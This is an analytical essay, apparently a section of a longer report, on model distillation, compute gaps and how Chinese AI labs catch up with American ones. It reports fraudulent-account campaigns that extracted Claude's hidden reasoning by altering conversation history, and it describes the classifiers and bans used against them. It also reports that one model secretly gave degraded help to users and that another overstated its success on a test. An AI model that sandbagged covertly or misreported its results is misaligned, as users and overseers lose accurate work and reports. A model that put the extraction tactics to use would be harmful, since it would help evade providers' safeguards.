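For a sentence that begins "The bird on the lake is a", the teacher might give duck 60%, goose 30% and swan 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 10% and 50%. If the follower can see the teacher's probabilities, the loss is 1.31, and this one example shows that the student's probability is too low for goose and too high for swan. If the follower can see only text, it gets one word, most likely "duck". The loss is then 0.92, and training makes both goose and swan less likely, even though the student's probability for goose was already too low. Other samples will contain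 "goose", and over many samples the average loss is again 1.31. The student can eventually learn the same probabilities from text, but it needs many more examples.

"Distillation" originally meant training a model on another model's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models in the US, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal these probabilities. Followers therefore have to train on the text those models produce. Anyone can compute all the probabilities from an open-weight model, although they are awkward to use if the two models divide text into different tokens.

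How much the student learns also depends on the kind of text it is trained on. A bare answer gives it only a result, while a full record of the teacher's reasoning includes the approaches the teacher abandoned and the points where it checked its work. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries failed 44% more often but was still a capable programmer. Without its score before distillation, we can't tell how much of that ability came from the summaries.

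### Graders and practice tasks

A follower can also learn from a rival's model without copying its answers, by having it grade the follower's own model during reinforcement learning. A simple program can grade arithmetic but can't judge whether a research plan is sensible. A stronger model can do this using a list of criteria. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, counts such grading as distillation too.

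A score contains much less information than a worked solution, but it applies to the student's own attempts, so the student can learn to do things the teacher never demonstrated. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, doubts that this helps followers much. Model graders give messy scores, and the strongest models are too expensive to grade every attempt in a large training run.

A follower can also use the rival's model to write training exercises. A programming exercise for an agent needs a request, a working computer environment and a test for whether the solution is correct. People can build these exercises by hand, but reinforcement learning may require tens of thousands of them.

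### How much of the teacher survives

DeepSeek's experiment with its R1 model shows how the result depends on the student's size. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The students were Qwen2.5 models of various sizes. AIME and MATH are sets of math problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
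| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, even the smallest student achieved 86% of R1's score. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, the smallest student beat guessing by only 8.8 points, while R1 beat it by 46.5. The largest student kept 80% of R1's margin over guessing, and the smallest kept 19%. MATH scores alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability the smallest student had copied.

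DeepSeek had ideal conditions for distillation because it owned the teacher model and could use all of its reasoning. A lab that distils a competitor's closed model usually gets less of that model's reasoning.

Epoch AI used these results to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary ones to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score. Evidence on broader ability is more limited. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size using a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

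From this, Epoch AI tentatively concluded in April 2026 that a follower can get close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. That saving probably wouldn't close the compute gap, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation made a follower's compute go four times as far, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times.

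### The price of a training set

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, a follower would pay $100,000 for that much text from a rival's model. If it threw away three out of four answers, it would need 16 billion tokens and pay $400,000. That is a little more than the yearly pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic, which Epoch AI puts at about $350,000.

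Training on the text also takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through four billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24, about 5,000 times as many. But the student was already a good pre-trained model, and a follower without one would have to pre-train one first.

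Commercial labs seem to collect far more than four billion tokens. The table applies the same price to estimates of what several Chinese labs took from Claude. The exact number of tokens per exchange isn't public, so the last three rows are rough estimates.

| Data | Tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 examples | 4 billion | $100,000 |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, low estimate | 150 billion | $3.75 million |
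| Moonshot and MiniMax, high estimate | 400 billion | $10 million |
| Alibaba, at 10,000 tokens per exchange | 1.5 trillion | $37.5 million |

Lambert made the estimates for Moonshot and MiniMax, and he considers that amount enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Epoch AI estimates 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone. The labs may have paid much less than list price, because some of their accounts used stolen credentials, or more than that price, because resellers take a cut.

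### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic first accused rivals by name on 23 February 2026. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

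Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying by this route can therefore start within a day of a model's release, although MiniMax still had to train a model on the outputs it collected.

A second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September and covered seven Chinese labs.

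| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu AI | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

SenseTime, the seventh lab, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. The requests may have been nearly as valuable as the answers. Lambert says good prompts are now often the hardest part of a training set to obtain.

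Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from connection data, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its competitors. The counts also include more than training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about its distillation research. When the US Commerce Department confronted Chinese officials at meetings in Chengdu in July, the officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

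Many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, points out that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a dispute over pirated books. American labs also distil one another's models. Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally do this.

### Did it close the gap?

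An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

After the February disclosure, Lambert said that quickly distilling some data from the leading model can greatly improve a skill for which a lab has no training process of its own. But he didn't think distillation was "a crucial factor" in the Chinese labs' post-training, and he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Sokhansanj also highlighted that figure in July, because DeepSeek was among China's strongest labs despite apparently having distilled so little.

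The September figures weaken this argument. Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in the entire earlier campaign. Some of those exchanges may have only served DeepSeek's customers, but a lab that goes to such trouble presumably expects to benefit.

Lambert also argues that, regardless of the number of exchanges, distillation now accounts for a smaller share of the improvement in post-training. A few years ago, most of that improvement came from fine-tuning on examples, so better examples made a large difference. Labs now get much more of it from reinforcement learning. He still expects distillation to be very useful when a lab enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. The first examples from a stronger model get the student model started, but a lot of work remains after that.

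The best evidence would come from a lab that suddenly lost access to a rival's outputs, and Zhipu may be such a case. It planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said new American limits on computing power could delay the model until 2027, so it will be hard to separate the two effects. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

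Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation altogether would be only a temporary setback. Independent labs would suffer most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance can use data from their own products.

### What automation adds

Distillation is already a form of automation. Writing DeepSeek's 800,000 examples by hand, at an hour each, would have taken about 400 person-years. Alibaba's exchanges with Claude peaked at nearly three million a day. At 10,000 tokens each, that rate would yield four billion tokens in about three hours.

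Leading labs also use their own models, including some they never release, to generate training examples. But a follower can train on the outputs of a model stronger than any it has, and the leader can't. If the leader's best model can't solve a problem, the lab has to find a solution through reinforcement learning or new research. This is one of the clearest reasons to expect AI to speed up imitation more than discovery, because every improvement in the leader's model also gives followers better outputs to train on.

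Collecting the answers is now so quick that most of the time goes on preparing prompts, removing bad data, building exercises and running the training. AI agents can help with all of this, and Anthropic's September account gives examples. Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data, write tasks and their solutions, and set up the tests. Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the computer environments its customers had been working in, so that a model could practise in them. SenseTime used it to write the distillation software, then to launch and monitor training runs.

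Alibaba went further and used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and study new model designs. This is ordinary AI research done with a rival's model, and it supports premise 1, that followers can use automated researchers too. It also shows why distillation is hard to isolate, since the same account can be used to generate training examples and to debug training code.

These cases show that agents do the work, but not how many weeks they save. Much of the benefit isn't specific to imitation, because a leader needs filtered data and well-built exercises just as much, and its agents may be better. But the follower also gains a reliable answer key in the rival's model. An agent that writes a difficult exercise for a leading lab has to make sure that the exercise has a solution and that the test recognises it, whereas a follower can give the exercise to the rival's model and see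 whether it succeeds.

Automation could also help followers respond faster to each release. If an agent detects a new model, tests where it beats the follower's own, and writes prompts for those skills, the follower could have a new training set within days. Reinforcement learning and testing would then take up nearly all of the follower's catch-up time.

### Where distillation runs out

A student that learns to predict its teacher's answers also learns the teacher's mistakes, which can limit the student's ability. A lab can raise that limit by filtering out wrong answers. If a teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem, and the lab can check the answers, four independent attempts per problem will produce a correct solution to about 97% of them. In practice a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the share will be lower, but the student's examples will still be better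 than the teacher's average answer.

Student models sometimes overtake their teachers. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and thinks much of the reason was that Anthropic distilled Opus into Sonnet. The teacher's ability is a firmer limit where nobody can check the answers automatically. It is also a firm limit for skills the teacher lacks altogether, because filtering can't find correct answers if the teacher produces none. The researchers in Shanghai warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

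The student model's size also limits how much it can copy. A small model can imitate a teacher's way of solving mathematics problems more easily than it can store all of the teacher's knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the breadth of its abilities. A follower that wants to match the leader across a broad range of tasks therefore needs a large pre-trained model and the chips to run it.

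When a follower trains on a rival's outputs, its lag may be longer in ordinary use than on benchmarks. The follower chooses which prompts to send, and it has good reason to choose ones that resemble well-known tests, because high scores attract customers and investors. OpenAI's own mini models often do worse than the full versions on questions that require a lot of knowledge. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert says that distillation helps Chinese labs with benchmarks but is "not a panacea". He observes that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

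The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Training on a particular model's answers sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Lambert reports that the makers of the leading open training sets have had trouble switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. So a leader's new model doesn't necessarily improve a follower's training data, and the follower has to run experiments to find out which teacher suits which student.

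Finally, a follower has to do its own reinforcement learning. Training on a rival's outputs teaches the follower's model what to do in the situations the rival's model got into. When the follower's model works by itself, it makes different mistakes and ends up in situations those outputs never covered. To learn how to recover, it has to train on its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

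Distillation makes the practice more productive at first. A model that solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries needs 1,000 attempts, on average, to produce one success to learn from. If examples from a rival raise its success rate to one in five, it needs only five. But the follower still has to do the rest of the training, which raises the rate from one in five to nine in ten, much as the leader did.

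### What labs do to prevent it

Hiding a model's reasoning is the oldest defence. OpenAI has done it since o1, and Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, probably for the same reason. Anthropic's newer models give users a summary. This defence fails if someone can trick the model into revealing its reasoning, and Anthropic says that several labs did so on a large scale.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes the company's response. New customers who connect their own software to recent Claude models can no longer alter the earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to extract the model's reasoning. Automatic classifiers look for extraction attempts and block a legitimate request less than once in 1,000 times. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay even for blocked requests. Anthropic has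 banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Other measures restrict who can use a model and for what. Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity if their behaviour looks suspicious. When its top public model, Claude Fable, receives an apparent distillation attempt, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told, according to a passage from Anthropic in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

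In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond restricting distillation and tried to limit how much Fable could help anyone develop a leading language model. Fable would give less effective help with such work without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Customers objected to the secrecy, and within days Anthropic apologised and promised to tell users whenever it happened (Willison, 2026). This safeguard threatens premise 1 more directly than the others because it is meant to stop rivals from renting an automated researcher.

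According to Anthropic, early evidence suggests that the October measures cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The benefit to followers has probably fallen by less. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1.5 trillion tokens, a 99 percent cut would leave 15 billion, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models. MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens would fall to between 1 and 10 billion. This comparison makes the distillers' position look somewhat better than it is, because Anthropic's figure refers to reasoning, which is only part of an exchange, and a student near today's frontier may need more and harder examples than the R1 students did.

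Distillers can also switch to another model. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American lab's best model, which Zhipu's staff judged easier to exploit. Anthropic has urged other companies to adopt similar defences, but they have little commercial reason to. Anthropic says it lost meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens.

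Labs can instead train legally on the outputs of open-weight models. The American lab Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of post-training for its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi learned some of its skills from Claude, Inkling may have acquired them without anyone at Thinking Machines breaking Anthropic's rules. To prevent this, a leading lab would have to stop every lab that publishes its weights from distilling its models, since other labs can train on the outputs of any that succeeds.

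### What governments have done

American law gives leading labs limited protection against rivals who train on their outputs. Sokhansanj explains that copyright doesn't cover text a machine wrote without enough human involvement, and that ordinary answers are hard to call trade secrets when any customer can get them. Breaking a company's terms of service isn't normally a crime. Labs have a better case against people who use false identities to get around a ban. Sokhansanj wrote in July that trade secret law would apply differently if distillers had obtained full, non-public reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic's September account provides such evidence, if a court accepts it.

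The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions. The Commerce Department raised the matter in Chengdu in July, and in September American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers of open-weight models on its trade blacklist or adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation.

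Congress has also considered limiting who can use the resulting models. A bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI or software built on it. The Senate's draft defence budget would ban the Defense Department from using ten Chinese developers' models, or any model substantially derived from them, including by distillation. These rules could reduce Chinese labs' income, but they wouldn't make it harder to copy an American model.

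A chip rule that took effect on 19 November may do more. It restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American processors in overseas data centres. Distillation can stretch a limited supply of computing power, but the student model still needs chips to train on. Chinese government guidance encourages companies to distil models for use in manufacturing, but does not tell them to use American ones.

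## Computing power, training time and access to the best models

A follower that has learned a leading lab's method, or collected millions of its model's answers, still needs chips and time to train its own model, and AI agents can't supply either. If leading labs have far more chips, premise 5 fails, however good the follower's agents are. The shortage is also a problem for premise 1, because AI researchers need chips to run, and the best AI researchers may belong to a rival.

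### The compute gap

Anthropic spends more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, according to figures published by Epoch AI. OpenAI's spending advantage over the two companies is even larger.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
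| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

If the two Chinese companies had kept spending at these rates all year, they would have spent about $624 million between them, and Anthropic's total would be 11 times as large. The ratio falls to about seven for research and training alone, because Anthropic's total also includes the many chips it needs to serve customers. Both ratios are rough, because Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of the year and the Chinese companies' spending was probably rising.

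Epoch AI proposes a test for any trick that might let a lab with little compute catch up: the trick has to help that lab more than it helps the labs with plenty. In symbols, where a "gain" is how many times further a lab's chips go with the trick than without it,

new gap = old gap × (leader's gain / follower's gain)

A training method that doubles what every lab gets from its chips leaves a tenfold gap in effective computing power unchanged. The gap grows to fifteenfold if the method triples what the leader gets but only doubles what the follower gets. Some methods favour large labs in this way. For example, the transformer, the network design behind most language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

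Copying helps followers only moderately more than it helps leading labs, because leading labs copy too. They read the papers other labs publish, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of capability, but an effect of that size makes it unlikely that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Distillation favours followers more clearly, but probably not by a factor of ten.

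Automated research may not speed up Chinese followers as much as leading labs, because AI agents need computing power to do research and the followers are short of chips rather than people. A junior researcher at DeepSeek earns roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, far less than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Over nine months, MiniMax spent $48 million on all its staff and $142 million on research compute. If AI did half of the staff's work for free, the savings would buy only 17% more research compute. The same calculation for Zhipu gives 20%. Epoch AI thinks that leading labs could widen the capability gap by running more of the best AI systems, even if the compute gap stayed the same.

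Agents could still help a lab with few chips by making its software use them more efficiently. The follower would gain more than the leader if the leader's code already had little room for improvement. So far, though, agents are weak at some of this work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found its agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

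Having chips doesn't guarantee a lead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 five companies could spend billions of dollars on a leading model, yet three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI was handing one of its two giant data centres to Anthropic because xAI couldn't use it. Google had fallen behind despite having almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined. It has since released its Gemini 4 models, which are among the strongest available, so a well-equipped follower can recover. Premise 5 is therefore much more plausible for a follower like Google than for one like MiniMax.

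### Why followers still pay for experiments

If copying removed the need to experiment, a follower would spend nearly all its research compute on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spent on these runs. MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their total spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu worked out how many arithmetic operations each released model had needed, converted these into hours of chip time, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.

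| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute over about a year | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Other research compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

The other spending went to experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released. Zhipu, a follower, spent more than seven times as much on these as on its final training runs. Copying clearly had not removed the need to find out what works. A follower has to adapt a borrowed method to its own data, chips and model, often without instructions. Followers also test their own ideas.

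MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip some experiments, perhaps with the help of distillation. But a video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low because the total still includes video research, but the share does depend heavily on one product. Denain and Wu decline to draw a firm conclusion about catching up from data on three companies.

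The shares are also a poor measure of how much copying saves overall. If a follower skipped nine out of ten experiments by copying, and also trained final models a tenth of the size, its share would be the same as the leader's even though it had avoided most of the leader's costs. MiniMax spent about $110 million on research compute other than final runs, while OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, 41 times as much. Copying probably accounts for some of that difference. The rest comes from OpenAI's wider range of work and more capable models.

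Agents may make this spending more important. Once they can write the code for an experiment in minutes, a lab will have more experiments ready than its chips can run, and a lab with more chips will run more of them. A follower can reduce its disadvantage by using what the leader has revealed to choose better experiments. A follower would also benefit if small experiments predicted results in large models well, since it can run many small ones.

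### Waiting for a training run

Suppose a follower learned everything about a leading lab's new model on the day of its release. If the method had to go into a new model of its own, the follower would still have to wait for a training run, perhaps for three months. The length of the wait depends on how many chips it has:

time = operations / (chips × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved)

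DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, can do about 989 trillion operations a second. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of that in practice. At 25%, a model like R1 would take 4.5 million chip-hours, which is 94 days on 2,000 chips. On 20,000 chips, it would take nine days if the work divided perfectly among them. It would actually take longer because the chips have to keep exchanging results, but using more chips still saves a great deal of time.

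Leading labs also have to wait for training runs to finish, because they tend to use their extra chips to train larger models rather than to finish sooner. A lab with ten times as many chips can put ten times as much computation into a three-month training run. When the follower starts training its copy, the leader has finished training the original and may already be training its successor. Both labs face a similar delay for each model, but the follower's begins later. Automation speeds up the work before and after a training run much more than the run itself.

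The quickest way for a follower to shorten the wait is to avoid pre-training a new model. It can add a reasoning method like o1's to a model it has already pre-trained, but it usually can't do this with a new network design. Followers can also train a smaller model and use distillation to recover some of the lost capability, though the model will be good at a narrower range of tasks. Or they can guess what the leader will release and begin a large training run beforehand. Starting early wastes little computing power if the guess is right, but a lab with few chips doesn't have enough to guess wrong many times.

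Agents save some time by noticing when a training run goes wrong. A run that fails at night may otherwise sit idle until morning. Udinmwen reports that by November, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks. OpenAI says agents also solve problems with its research infrastructure so well that one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. A follower can use agents for the same jobs, and may benefit more if it has fewer experienced engineers.

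### Renting, owning or downloading an AI researcher

A follower can get automated researchers by renting a leading lab's released model, using its own weaker model, or running somebody else's open-weight model. Renting usually provides the strongest agent. It also leaves the follower's own chips free for experiments, because the agent runs on the leading lab's chips. This second advantage matters especially to Chinese labs.

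Renting AI agents on the scale that leading labs now use them is expensive. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that is $150,000, about as much as a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day. Giving 100 researchers that much for a year would cost a follower $175 million, more than MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI now use $23,000 worth a day.

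A leading lab pays less than list price to use its own model. Anthropic's cost of serving customers in 2025 was about 60% of its revenue, so $600 of use at list price would have cost it about $360 on average. The discount is effectively smaller when chips are scarce, because the company can't serve customers with the chips its employees' agents are using. Second Thoughts describes such a shortage in spring 2026, when demand for agents was growing faster than the supply of chips and Anthropic was tightening its usage limits.

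Even a company with a large AI lab may prefer to rent a rival's model. Second Thoughts reports that engineers at Google DeepMind liked Claude better than Google's own tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. This was before Gemini 4, but it is good evidence for premise 1, because a follower with plenty of money and chips was doing some of its work with a rival's agent.

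Chinese labs have to evade Anthropic's restrictions to do the same, and Anthropic says several have used Claude for research as well as for collecting answers. Anthropic has an interest in making such use look important, but the labs presumably did find Claude better than their own models, because they went to considerable trouble to get it when they could have used their own for only the cost of the chips.

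The quality of a follower's model matters because agents save little time until they are fairly reliable. MiniMax-M2.7 greatly overstated its success in Salunkhe and colleagues' replication test, so researchers who relied on it would have to check all of its output. A follower can improve its agent by training it for research, as Falck and colleagues did, but their agent still depended on GPT-5.5 to write its code.

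A follower can download the best open-weight model available, adapt it to its own software and run as many copies as its chips allow, and nobody can withdraw the model. Chips are a serious constraint for Chinese labs. According to Second Thoughts, China has nowhere near enough data centres to use AI as intensively as the US has begun to. If a lab has only enough chips for its experiments, running agents leaves fewer for the experiments.

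Leading labs have less control over rivals in their own country. An American follower faces no export controls and can usually buy access to a competitor's best released model, subject to the terms of service. But it may be unable to use the competitor's newest model, which may still be unreleased.

### Models that labs keep for themselves

In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were using Claude Mythos for their daily work, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic has since made a version of its strongest model generally available as Fable. In the months between, rivals could not study what Mythos did or use it for research.

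When a lab keeps a new model to itself, a follower starts copying it later because it can't examine the model, and does its other research more slowly than it could have because it can't use the model. If the lab does this for four months, and research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the best one outsiders can rent, the lab does work that would take outsiders six months. It therefore gains two months on them, in addition to the delay in copying. If research goes only 1.1 times as fast with the new model, the lab gains less than two weeks.

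Labs sometimes give a model to selected users before releasing it more widely. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google gave the model to trusted cyber defenders at the start of October and said that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists Argon among four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, so most outsiders waited roughly two to seven weeks. Rivals knew from the announcement that such a model was possible, but they had to wait longer to use it.

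Withholding a model is expensive for a company that depends on customers. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were $9.7 billion, more than twice its revenue. A shortage of chips makes withholding less expensive, because a lab that can already sell all its spare computing power to people using its older models loses less by keeping the newest one for its own staff. Scarce chips could therefore lead labs to withhold models for longer, which would weaken both premises 1 and 4.

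### How much leading labs gain from their own models

If a model barely speeds up research at the lab that made it, followers without access to it lose little. Google DeepMind's statements about how much its models speed up its own research appear to conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but added that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

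According to Faisal, Koray Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* at the end of November that AI's help was a major factor in the quality of recent Gemini models and the speed of their release. AI systems now help the lab's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

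Both statements could be true. If improvements are becoming harder to find, AI may have played a major part by keeping progress from slowing, without accelerating it. AI's contribution may also have grown by the time Kavukcuoglu spoke, after three more models had come out. The release schedule is weak evidence of that, however, since four variants of one generation can share much of their development. The October finding deserves more weight because Google based it on measurements of the whole process.

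OpenAI's evidence also leaves room for doubt. Its researchers who run experiments ran a record number per person in August 2026, but the company's computing power had grown too. The Rundown AI points out that this makes it hard to isolate the agents' contribution, and that OpenAI has made no controlled comparison with its competitors. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

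A change in security rules that August showed that even a lab with billions of dollars' worth of compute had other experiments waiting for chips. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and in the following week the chips assigned to certain reinforcement learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models.

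Agents also do less inside these labs than benchmarks suggest. METR measures an AI system's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from such benchmarks with the labs' internal data. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times the real length at OpenAI and 41 times the real length at Google. According to Udinmwen's summary of the data OpenAI published in November, agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

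These results suggest that having the best agents gives a lab only a modest advantage so far. But METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which suggests a larger advantage, at least at that company. If METR is right, a follower that can use only much weaker agents is already falling further behind.

### Losing access to chips

Chinese labs have got around American export controls partly by renting computing power abroad. Data centres outside China could buy Nvidia's advanced chips, which Chinese companies could then use remotely. The American chip rule of November 2026 closes much of this route by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

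Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This implies that Moonshot doesn't expect agents to make up for missing chips, even though its own models are among the best open-weight models.

Agents might not help much if most of the time between releases is spent waiting for experiments and training. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months, with two months of work that agents could speed up and four months of waiting. If losing foreign chips stretched the waiting to ten months, the interval would be a year. Agents that did the two months of work ten times faster would shorten it only to 10.2 months.

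The forecast describes the worst case, because the government may grant some of the licences the rule requires. A Chinese company also has reason to emphasise the harm if it wants the rule relaxed. Moonshot would presumably adapt, for instance by training smaller models or running fewer experiments. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of compute pushes labs to gamble on ideas that would save a lot of it. DeepSeek's more efficient methods for attention and reinforcement learning are examples.

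In April, before the rule, Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. American companies were building data centres that would each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Epoch AI was much less certain about later years, because Chinese labs might smuggle or rent more chips and Chinese factories might learn to make better ones.

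Some Chinese labs are preparing to rely on domestic chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) describes a ByteDance advertisement that gives priority to people who can make AI software run well on chips such as Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's. Zhipu says it trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, though an image model is a much easier test than a leading language model. Moving to unfamiliar chips also means rewriting a good deal of software. Agents could help with that, but they can't increase the number of chips that Chinese factories produce.

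## How far behind followers have been since 2023

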